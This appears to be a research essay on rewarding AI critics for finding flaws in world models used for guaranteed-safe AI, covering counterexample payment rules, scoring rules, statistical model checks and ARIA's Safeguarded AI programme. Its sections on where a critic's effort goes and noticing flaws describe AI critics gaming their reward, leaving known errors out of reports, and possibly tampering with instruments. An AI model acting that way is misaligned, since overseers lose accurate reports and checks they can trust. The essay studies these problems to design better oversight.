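# Rewarding critiques of world models that lack a checkable counterexample

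## World models, AI critics and payment for verified counterexamples

A world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to an AI system's actions. Some researchers hope to base safety guarantees on world models. Before an AI system acts, a program would use the world model to work out the action's consequences and prove that the action stays within agreed limits. The guarantee can be no better than the world model. AI systems may well write much of that model, faster than people can read it, so other AI systems could be rewarded for finding faults in it. The reward could be money for the team that runs the fault-finding system, or the score used to train that system.

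The simplest payment rule rewards only a checkable counterexample, meaning a specific case that a mechanical procedure can confirm to be an error in the model. This rule has many strengths, but it pays critics nothing for pointing out a badly chosen variable or a slightly wrong probability, because no single case refutes either.

### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research agendas under the name guaranteed-safe AI. The agendas share three parts. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

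One of their examples is screening the DNA that customers order from a synthesis company. The specification requires the AI system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier must show that the risk from any approved sequence stays below a conservative bound. If the model is wrong about that relationship, the company could still ship something dangerous even if the proof has no errors.

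The formal definition makes the dependence plain. A world model is a function

$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification takes two inputs, the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the model *m*, and gives a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number. The real world appears nowhere among the inputs.

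Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err towards allowing too many possible outcomes. So omissions count as faults, just like false predictions.

A guarantee can account for doubt about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. But ε is hard to know, and finding it is roughly what a payer would want critics to do.

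### Levels of world model

World models differ a great deal in how much trust they deserve. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator serves as the model, and nobody can see inside it.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which set out what influences what and with what probabilities. People can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
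- Level 3: the model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, and human experts in the field have audited all of it.
- Level 4: someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Roughly, whatever the detailed physics allows, the coarser model allows too.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world.

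One system can combine models of different levels, such as a very strong model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. Writing one by hand may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so the paper suggests having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that includes random choices. Such a program would be at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. AI critics seem most useful at these levels, where the model is readable in principle but too long for human experts to read closely.

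### Stating a set of probabilities

The function above returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because authors often have no good basis for choosing a single probability. The paper distinguishes Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability can express, from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows which probability to use. An author who thinks a pump fails in between 1% and 5% of weeks, but can't narrow the range, may include every distribution in that range in the model. Statisticians call such a set a credal set. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

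The main use is in modelling human behaviour. We may not be able to write a model of a person that is both readable and accurate, so the model's author can instead specify a class of things the person might do and require the verifier to check each one.

When critics are paid for counterexamples, a world model's author can avoid refutation by widening the sets of outcomes the model allows. A model that allows every outcome can never be refuted, but the verifier can't use it to prove safety, because it also allows every disaster. The author therefore has to balance the risk of refutation against the risk of having no safety guarantee to offer.

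### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme to develop the approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, set out plans for a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within its specification. Trust in the gatekeeper was to rest on world models audited by teams of humans. ARIA also planned to give a single organisation £18m for the machine learning.

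ARIA dropped that award in late 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. Many of the abilities that the £18m was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. ARIA also dropped the planned demonstrations in physical systems. On the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency put the budget at £59m and said it would concentrate its demonstrations on cybersecurity.

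Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, she moved the £18m into open-source software that large groups of AI agents can use to write formal models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that a timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely.

Ammann's important point for critics is that, as machines take over the search for proofs, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small program can check a proof, but no program can check the assumptions against the world in the same way. She wants tools that help people audit those assumptions by revealing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs, and these would be a natural source of counterexamples. For scientific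 models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can be wrong, so someone would still have to look for errors.

### One payment, from submission to payout

Any payment scheme has an author (the AI system or team that writes the world model), a critic that looks for flaws in the model, and a payer that rewards the critic.

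In a hypothetical case, an AI system controls the refrigeration in a vaccine store, and its safety certificate depends on a world model. According to the model, if the door is shut and the compressor is running, the thermometer will read between 2 °C and 8 °C a minute later. Every distribution in the model's set gives probability zero to a higher reading. A critic searches the store's records and finds a night when the thermometer read 9.1 °C under those conditions.

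1. The critic submits the number of the log entry, the state and action that came before it, and the reading that the model rules out.
2. The payer's checking program looks up the entry in a log that the critic cannot edit, and confirms that the details match.
3. The program feeds the earlier state and action into the world model and computes the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to a reading of 9.1 °C. The answer is zero, so the claim stands.
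4. The payer pays a fixed sum and sends the case to the author.
5. The author repairs the model, and the verifier runs again, because the old certificate rested on a false premise. The payer checks later claims against the repaired version, so the critic can't collect a second time for 9.2 °C a minute afterwards.

A state *s*, an action *a* and an observation *o* from the log form a counterexample if μ(*o*) = 0 for every distribution μ in *m*(*s*, *a*). The log records thermometer readings rather than actual temperatures, so a broken thermometer would also refute this model. That seems right, since the author did not allow for broken thermometers.

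Checking a counterexample takes one look-up and one run of the model, however long the critic spent searching. A critic that invents flaws earns nothing, because an invented log entry fails the check. The payer doesn't need to understand or trust the critic, which may be a much more capable system whose motives nobody can discern. Proof-checking has the same advantage. ARIA argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a compact checker can confirm a proof no matter how a machine found it.

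The comparison is imperfect because a proof-checker needs only the proof, while this payer also relies on the log and on the translation of log entries into the model's variables. A critic that could warm the thermometer could manufacture its own evidence, so the payer has to keep critics away from the instruments as well as the records.

### Calibration, scoring rules and likelihood ratios

Most statements in a world model are probabilities strictly between zero and one, and judging them takes some vocabulary from statistics.

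A forecaster or model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, a breakdown should occur in about 10% of the weeks to which it assigns a 10% chance of one. Calibration alone has limited value, because a model that assigns every week the long-run average probability is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish risky weeks from safe ones.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its true belief. Paying a forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome may look sensible, but this rule is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster that believes rain is 70% likely expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 70%, and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

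The logarithmic score fixes this by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*.

In the vaccine store example, suppose the compressor breaks down in 10% of weeks, but the world model gives a weekly probability of 2% and a critic gives 10%.

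| | World model (2%) | Critic (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a week with a breakdown | −3.91 | −2.30 |
| Score in a week without one | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Average over many weeks | −0.41 | −0.33 |

The world model scores slightly better in most weeks but loses on average because of the rare week when the compressor fails. A critic that overstated the danger at 20% would also do worse on average, scoring −0.36, than one that gave the honest 10%.

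A likelihood ratio is the probability one model gave to what happened, divided by the probability another model gave to it. The critic gave a breakdown a probability of 0.10 and the world model gave it 0.02, so a week with a breakdown favours the critic by a ratio of 5. A week without one slightly favours the world model, since 0.90/0.98 is about 0.918. The ratios multiply if the weeks are independent, so twenty weeks with two breakdowns give 5² × 0.918¹⁸, or about 5.4 in the critic's favour. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two models' logarithmic scores, so both carry the same evidence.

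The 9.1 °C reading is an extreme case under this scheme. The world model gave it probability zero, so the model's logarithmic score is minus infinity, and it loses by an infinite ratio to any rival that gave the reading a positive probability. The model is also off by a factor of five about the compressor, but no possible week could contradict it there, so the critic who noticed the error earns nothing under the counterexample rule.

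### Has anyone paid such critics?

Nobody appears to have published or tried a payment rule specifically for critics of guaranteed-safe AI world models. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a company could have one internally or it could go by another name. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could critique proposed safety specifications and find cases where two of them disagree, but they don't extend the suggestion to world models or propose rewards.

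The nearest proposal is *Gaia Network*, a plan for a shared web of causal models whose prototype, from the company Digital Gaia, dealt with farming and conservation projects. Participants would price each contribution by how much it reduces "free energy", a quantity from Bayesian statistics that is at least as large as the negative of the logarithmic score, so the scheme is related to the scoring above. *Gaia Network* reports that the pilot did not fully implement or validate these economics, and that turning the accounting into prices needs further work. The scheme seems to reward people who improve a model, and it is unclear what it would pay someone who could only show that a model was bad.

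The same proposal quotes an earlier plan of Dalrymple's in which some AI "modelers" would search for sequences of events that the formal model allows but that humans would find very surprising. These modelers would be doing a critic's job by looking for places where the model allows too much, which is the opposite of the error in the vaccine store. Nobody can settle such a case by checking a log, because the surprising event never happened. The quoted passage doesn't mention payment.

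ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026, worth £20m in total, does involve payment. Three to six "blue teams" build software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and an independent "red team" gets one week of each cycle to attack the results. The red team reports what it tried and supplies reproducible evidence of any successful break. ARIA also asks red team applicants how they would handle gaps in specifications and doubtful assumptions, which are similar to flaws in a world model.

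But the targets are software, and the red team works under a £2–3m service contract with payments tied to the cycles, not to the number of flaws. The team can therefore report a dubious assumption without an exploit to prove it, but earns nothing extra for finding one. On its updated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says only that it will announce the successful teams in the coming months, and it reports no results from the red team.

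## Flaws that no single counterexample can show

Suppose an AI system manages the power supply of a hospital that has two backup generators. Each generator fails on 1% of storm days. The world model treats the two failures as independent, so it puts the chance of both failing on the same storm day at 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The safety specification allows up to 0.1%, so the verifier certifies the system.

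A critic objects that severe cold thickens the fuel in both tanks. The second generator therefore fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, and both fail on 0.3% of storm days. That is thirty times the model's figure and three times the limit.

| On a given storm day | World model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither generator fails | 98.01% | 98.3% |
| Exactly one fails | 1.98% | 1.4% |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.3% |

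Either generator's repair log is consistent with both the model and the critic's account, because the generator's failure rate is 1% in both. A day without failures is also consistent with both. A double failure would be thirty times as likely on the critic's account, but it is still possible under the model, so it is not a checkable counterexample. A payer who rewards only checkable counterexamples would therefore not have to pay the critic.

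Engineers do rely on this kind of multiplication. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, then both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². They suggest the rule could apply to a self-driving car's sensors, or to a group of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. But fog can blind two sensors at once, and AI models with similar training data may well miss the same inputs.

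### What it would take to prove each flaw

Miscalibrated probabilities are the simplest case. As with the compressor in the vaccine store, no single outcome can refute the model's probability. Proving it wrong requires counting outcomes over many days on which the model gave the same probability. The same is true of a range of probabilities that is too narrow to include the true one. If an author states that a pump fails in 1% to 5% of weeks, and the true rate is 8%, any single week's outcome is still possible under every probability in the range.

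Detecting a false assumption of independence also takes counting, in this case counting the days when both generators failed. A century of records for each generator would not help if nobody noted which failures fell on the same day. If we know only that each generator fails on 1% of storm days, the chance of a double failure could be anything from zero (they never fail together) to 1% (they always do). The model's 0.01% and the critic's 0.3% both lie in that range. The model's figure came from the assumption of independence, not from the single-generator data.

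A missing variable, here temperature, is harder to prove because the log may not contain it. Suppose one storm day in thirty is severely cold, each generator independently has a 30% chance of failing on those days, and neither fails on milder days. Each generator then fails on 1% of storm days and both fail on 0.3%, exactly as in the critic's account. Correcting the joint figure to 0.3% would still not fully repair the model. The chance of a double failure is 9% on a cold storm day and zero on a mild one, and a model without temperature can only give the average. No log entry contradicts that average, since the model makes no separate prediction for cold days. The critic has to bring in a measurement from outside the model and show that the outcomes depend on it.

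AI critics may be especially bad at noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together, the systems caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A deleted sentence is only loosely similar to a missing cause, but in both cases the critic has no faulty passage to point to.

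A model can also be true at its own level of detail but too coarse for the safety question. Suppose it records only whether at least one generator ran on each storm day. The ventilators' batteries last half an hour, and on some days the working generator takes an hour to start. The model correctly records that a generator ran on those days. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the specification, and that a more abstract model may make proofs easier but be less accurate. A critic could prove this flaw with two days that the model describes identically, one safe and one not, though neither day alone would contradict the model.

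A range that is too wide can't be refuted, but it leaves the author without the guarantee. If the author stated only that the chance of a double failure is between 0 and 1%, the worst case would exceed the 0.1% limit, and the hospital would get no certificate even if the generators are independent. A critic can show that the range is wider than necessary only by justifying a narrower one.

Claims about counterfactuals are the hardest to check, because a log records only what did happen. Suppose the critic's 0.3% is right, but the cause is overload instead of cold. When one generator fails, the other takes the full load and sometimes burns out. Both causes can produce the same figures for every combination of failures, but heating the generator house would prevent double failures if cold is the cause and do little if overload is. An experiment over many storm days could show whether heating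 works, but no experiment could show whether it would have kept the hospital's lights on during one particular night last winter.

Safety specifications may well depend on such claims. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for causal counterfactual queries, and for definitions of harm based on how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives an example from driving. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but a safety case must show how worsening visibility changes the risk.

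### Where a critic's effort goes

Rewarding critics only for counterexamples draws them away from structural criticism. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic model. A worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Because effort on one task leaves less for the rest, a bonus for an easily measured task shifts effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure. This can explain why an employer might pay a flat wage even when it can measure output well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

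Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. Let *w* be the value the payer places on a kind of finding and *r* the reward for it. Let λ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the critic follows the reward instead of the payer's real aims. The critic then behaves as if a rewarded kind of finding were worth λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and an unrewarded kind only (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that the critic never puts more effort into the unrewarded kind than the payer would want. It puts in strictly less if both kinds of work have the same diminishing returns and it spends some time on each.

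For example, suppose a critic has 100 hours to divide between bugs that it can prove from the log and structural flaws that it cannot. The payer values both equally (*w* = 1), but pays 1 per bug and nothing for structural flaws. If findings of each kind grow with the square root of the hours spent on them, the critic earns the most by splitting its hours in proportion to the squares of the two payments.

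| | Hours on bugs | Hours on structural flaws | Value to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the payer would choose | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| λ = 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| λ = 0.5, payment for bugs doubled | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| λ = 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| λ = 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If a payer worried about safety doubled the bounty, the critic would find more bugs but fewer structural flaws. Buying more of the critic's time helps a little, since at λ = 0.5 the critic would spend 200 of 1,000 hours on structural work. At λ = 1, no amount of time helps.

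Nobody seems to have measured λ for critics of world models, so the table illustrates only the direction of the effect, not its size. A critic trained on this reward alone would probably end up near the bottom rows. The flat wage would do little to fix this during training, because an AI system can't learn from a reward that never changes. It makes more sense for a critic that is already trained, or for a human red team on a service contract.

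Research on training and testing AI critics provides some evidence of the same pattern. In the training experiments in *Critique-RL* (2025), critics became more helpful, but their ability to tell good answers from bad lagged so far behind that training could collapse. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests reviewers on 357 planted errors, which its designers made "objective" and "localisable" so that they could score the results. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a developer who optimises for it will get critics that are good at localisable errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. They found that AI reviewers inflated minor issues and had a limited grasp of subfield-specific methods. The study did not test whether training rewards were the cause.

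### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

Experiments on neural networks give a payer reasons to doubt that a long record of accurate predictions means a model has roughly the right structure. In these experiments, networks learn to predict sequences, and researchers then try to infer the world model behind the predictions. That model is implicit, unlike the readable ones that most guaranteed-safe AI work aims for, so the results apply most directly to trained simulators.

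In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides. Nearly all its turns were legal, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any legal continuation of one route is also legal for the other, but the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for consistency.

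The problem appeared when the researchers forced the model to take detours. Replacing about 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%.

Their toy example shows why checking one move at a time reveals so little. In a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full, a move is legal whenever its column has space. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet on a board 1,000 rows high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

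Even a clear failure doesn't show which flaw caused it. The 2024 study also reconstructed a street map from the routes of a model that had learned from random walks, and the map contained physically impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read off when the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. The model made illegal turns because it lost its place on its internal map. In a model trained on shortest routes, they could reach that accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, so its map was weak. A critic who inferred a bad map from illegal turns would have been wrong about the first model and right about the second, but a rule that rewards finding illegal turns would have rewarded both critiques equally.

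Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with simulated planets. Their transformer predicted orbits with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The five formulas they recovered were nonsensical and varied with the sample of solar systems, and three left out distance.

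Transformers can overcome this limit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got better results by feeding in positions as continuous numbers and adding noise during training. What the network learned depended on how much of the planet's past motion it was given. With a long history it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and with a short one it computed forces, as Newton did. Either approach can predict an undisturbed orbit, but if something knocked the planet off course, a curve fitted to the old orbit would presumably predict its path wrongly. This matters for a world model in a safety proof, because the model has to predict what happens when an AI system intervenes.

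### Noticing a flaw without stating it

There is also some evidence that AI models detect flaws that they don't put into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to judge whether an answer had flaws and to write critiques of it. To compare the two abilities, they had a model produce two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's judgement of whether each answer was flawed, and the other used people's ratings of how severe the flaws in its critiques were.

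On summaries of texts, selecting answers by the model's judgement gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a model recognises the style of a human writer whose summaries are often poor, without having found anything wrong with this one. Such a hunch is informative, but it gets no reward under the counterexample rule.

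Critiques sometimes do better than judgements, as Saunders and colleagues found on addition and on a reading test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a similar result for code. In the 10% of cases where a model trained to detect tampering was most confidently wrong, the critics found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

More recent measurements also vary a good deal between models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the written reasoning of several models. On one set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer without openly correcting the mistake in 55–78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. A small Qwen model openly corrected it in about 43% of cases on the same problems. In *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewer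 sometimes noted an error in its investigation log and then left it out of the final review.

A critique can also point to the right place without showing that anything is wrong there. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 models pairs of medical notes, one note at a time. The notes in each pair differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Thirteen of the models did worse than random guessing at getting both notes right. They often cited the relevant sentence but gave the same verdict on both versions. These were open models of up to 70 billion parameters without special training for the task, so the strongest current systems may do much better. Still, anyone who rewards critics for naming a suspicious assumption would need to check that they don't also name it when it is sound.

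### Does every dangerous flaw eventually produce a counterexample?

One could defend the counterexample rule by arguing that any flaw that changes what happens will eventually show up in an event somebody can check, and that any other flaw is harmless. The taxi models support this view, since their hidden inconsistency led to illegal turns during detours, which anyone with a street map could confirm.

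The Myhill–Nerode theorem also supports this for deterministic systems with finitely many states, once any duplicate states have been merged. For any two remaining states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A model that treats the two states as the same must therefore be wrong about some sequence that a program can check. That sequence may be hard to find. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect Four positions that a sequence of four moves distinguishes, but that about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not.

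The theorem, however, is about which outcomes are possible, and many dangerous flaws are errors about how probable those outcomes are. The generator model and the critic allow exactly the same outcomes on every storm day, so no record of storms, however long, is possible under one account and impossible under the other. Even a total power loss at the hospital would not strictly disprove the model.

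Waiting is also risky. If the critic is right and there are twenty storm days a year, a double failure happens about once in 17 years, and there is a 74% chance that five years pass without one. The first strong evidence could be the accident that the certificate was supposed to rule out. Testing before deployment doesn't reliably produce that evidence sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

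An AI system that acts on a flawed world model may never collect the evidence that would expose the flaw. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that heaters in the generator house would start a fire. The system then never switches them on, so the log never contains evidence that they are safe, and the generators keep freezing.

The reply is most convincing where the world is deterministic and tests are easy to run, as with much software. There a payer can reasonably ask a critic to turn a structural worry into a failing case. For the generators, defenders of the reply could count a long run of storm days as one large counterexample if the whole run is very unlikely under the model. That seems reasonable, but the payer can no longer simply check whether the model gave an outcome probability zero, and needs a threshold for how unlikely a run must be to count.

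## Turning a structural objection into a statistical test

Statisticians have a routine for deciding how unlikely a run of data must be under a model before it counts against that model. To use it, the critic names a summary statistic, a single number that a program can compute from a dataset, and predicts that the real data will differ on it from data simulated with the model. If the critic objects that the failures of the hospital's generators are not independent, the statistic could be the number of storm days on which both generators failed. The payer can compute that number without judging the critic's argument about cold fuel.

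### Posterior predictive checks

The usual form of this test is the posterior predictive check. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) traces it to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984, which Gelman, Meng and Stern developed more fully in 1996. It has four steps:

1. Fit any unknown quantities in the model to data, then use the model to simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one.
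2. Compute the statistic on each simulated dataset. The results show what values to expect if the model is right.
3. Compute the statistic on the real data.
4. Find the share of simulated datasets with a value at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose the hospital's log covers 1,000 storm days and contains three double failures, while the model predicts an average of 0.1 for a log of that length. About 90% of simulated logs contain none, and about 1.6 in 10,000 contain three or more, so the p-value is about 0.00016. The payer needs many simulations to estimate this p-value, because a batch of 1,000 simulated logs would probably include none with three or more double failures.

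The payer must also allow for the number of tests. If a critic submits 20 independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one wrongly rejects a correct model is 64%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 20 tests, 0.00016 becomes 0.003, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Two double failures would not have been enough, since their p-value of 0.0047 becomes 0.09.

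When a world model returns a set of distributions, the payer has to compute a p-value for each one and use the largest. If an author states that a pump fails in 1% to 5% of weeks, and it fails in 40 of 500 weeks, the largest p-value is the one for 5%, about 0.003.

If the author fitted the model to the same log that the payer uses for the test, the model has already adapted to the data, so a real misfit looks smaller than it is. These checks therefore often miss flaws, according to *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022). They can also raise false alarms at up to twice the stated rate, as *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows. The payer could keep some data back for testing, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns that this leaves less data for fitting and may make flaws harder to detect.

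### CriticAL

Choosing a revealing statistic normally takes expertise in both statistics and the subject. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to choose it. The language model receives the code of the model under criticism and a description of the dataset, but not the data or the model's predictions. It writes each statistic as a short Python function. A program runs the function on real and simulated data, computes the p-value, applies the Bonferroni correction and discards results that are not significant. The language model then explains the remaining discrepancies in words.

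Li and colleagues first tested CriticAL on artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. They made each radon reading depend on the local uranium level and the floor of the house, and added irrelevant columns for county and soil. The model under criticism used only uranium. CriticAL wrote 20 critiques, of which five were significant at the 0.01 level. Four correctly identified the floor as the missing variable. The fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but did not explain why.

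The CriticAL paper also had a language model write 20 critiques from the data and the predictions, without any tests. Its advice was generic, and when another AI system used it to revise the radon model, that system often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones. CriticAL's critiques mostly led to the right change, which was to add the floor column. But that column was already in the dataset, while the critic of the generator model would have to think of temperature and then find the records.

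Li and colleagues measured CriticAL's error rates by pairing datasets with either the correct model or a deliberately wrong one, such as a bell curve for data with many extreme values. CriticAL proposed 24 statistics for each pair. When the model was correct, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. When the model was wrong, CriticAL caught the flaw more often than a standard check of the mean and variance did, at every false alarm rate they allowed.

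The critiques also helped improve expert-written models of real data. When an AI system revised the models using CriticAL's critiques, the revised models beat the originals by more than two standard errors on 82% of datasets. They beat revisions based on critiques from an AI that saw only the model's code on 53% of datasets and lost to them on 29%. For this experiment, Li and colleagues kept the best of several revisions and loosened the corrected threshold to 0.15, so some of the useful critiques might have earned no reward at a threshold of 0.05.

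### Later systems

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapted CriticAL for a system that runs psychology experiments, here on which sequences of coin flips people find random. An AI critic writes eight statistics, and another AI proposes new theories in response to any that are significant at 0.05. The researchers told the critic to commit to its statistics before running them, but they didn't correct for the number of tests. With eight independent tests, even a correct theory would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. That does little harm if the only result is another theory to try, but someone paying for critiques would be paying for false alarms.

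*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about world models. It studies probabilistic programs, which language models may well use to write world models. It introduces a benchmark of 200 flawed programs with 14 types of flaw. Every program ran, and ordinary software tests caught none of the flaws.

| Method | Flawed programs caught |
|---|---|
| Software tests | 0% |
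| Posterior predictive checks and other standard diagnostics | 62% |
| The same, plus a comparison with a small library of standard models | 78% |
| Diagnostics plus a comparison with the correct program | 88% |

Each of the statistical methods wrongly flagged about 2% of correct programs. The predictive checks used only the mean, spread, maximum and number of zeros, so a critic that tailors its statistics might do better. Detection was lowest, at 26%, for programs that used the wrong formula to turn inputs into predictions, because these programs often still matched the broad features of the data.

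Xu and colleagues also asked language models to repair flaws that were invisible in the code. GPT-5.1 fixed 33% when told only that the program might be wrong, and 92% when given the diagnostics. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its program had passed the software tests cut its success rate from 75% to 25%. Each figure comes from only 12 attempts, but they suggest that statistical critiques are useful to the program's author as well as to whoever rewards the critique.

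Rewards based on statistical tests can also be used in training. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fisher-R1* that current AI agents did not reliably choose and run hypothesis tests, and that rewarding an agent for verified statistical results made it substantially more reliable. They rewarded correct answers on synthetic tasks, which is safer than rewarding significant results.

### Naming a subgroup

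A critic can also name a group of cases for which the model's probabilities are wrong. A model may be well calibrated overall because it overstates the risk for some cases and understates it for others. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires calibration within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. For each group *g* and each stated probability *v*, it requires

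$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - v)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{x \in g,\ p(x) = v\}\big]\right| \le \alpha$$

Here *y* is 1 if the event happens in case *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for that case. The indicator **1** picks out members of the group that received probability *v*, and α is the tolerance. An auditor looks for a group that breaks the rule. A critic could submit a definition such as "storm days below −15 °C", and the payer would compare the model's probability with how often the event happened on those days.

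A well-chosen group can greatly reduce the data needed. In the earlier case where temperature was the missing variable, each generator fails on 30% of severely cold storm days and never on milder ones, but the model puts the risk at 1% on both kinds of day. The critic could count double failures on all storm days, but would need much less data to count failures of either generator on cold days only.

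| | Double failures, all storm days | Failures of either generator, cold days |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 storm days | 90 storm days, 3 of them cold |
| Failures predicted by the model | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Failures predicted by the critic | 3 | 1.8 |
| Failures needed for payment | 3 | 2 |
| p-value at that number, corrected for 20 tests | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Chance that the critic, if right, gets paid | 58% | 58% |

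If the critic names the cold days, it has the same chance of earning the reward with less than a tenth of the data, and it doesn't need to wait for a double failure.

Posterior predictive checks and subgroup audits are closely related. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) studies whether any test in a given family can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the model's predicted probabilities. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains that, if the tests can also use those probabilities, passing them all is equivalent to multicalibration.

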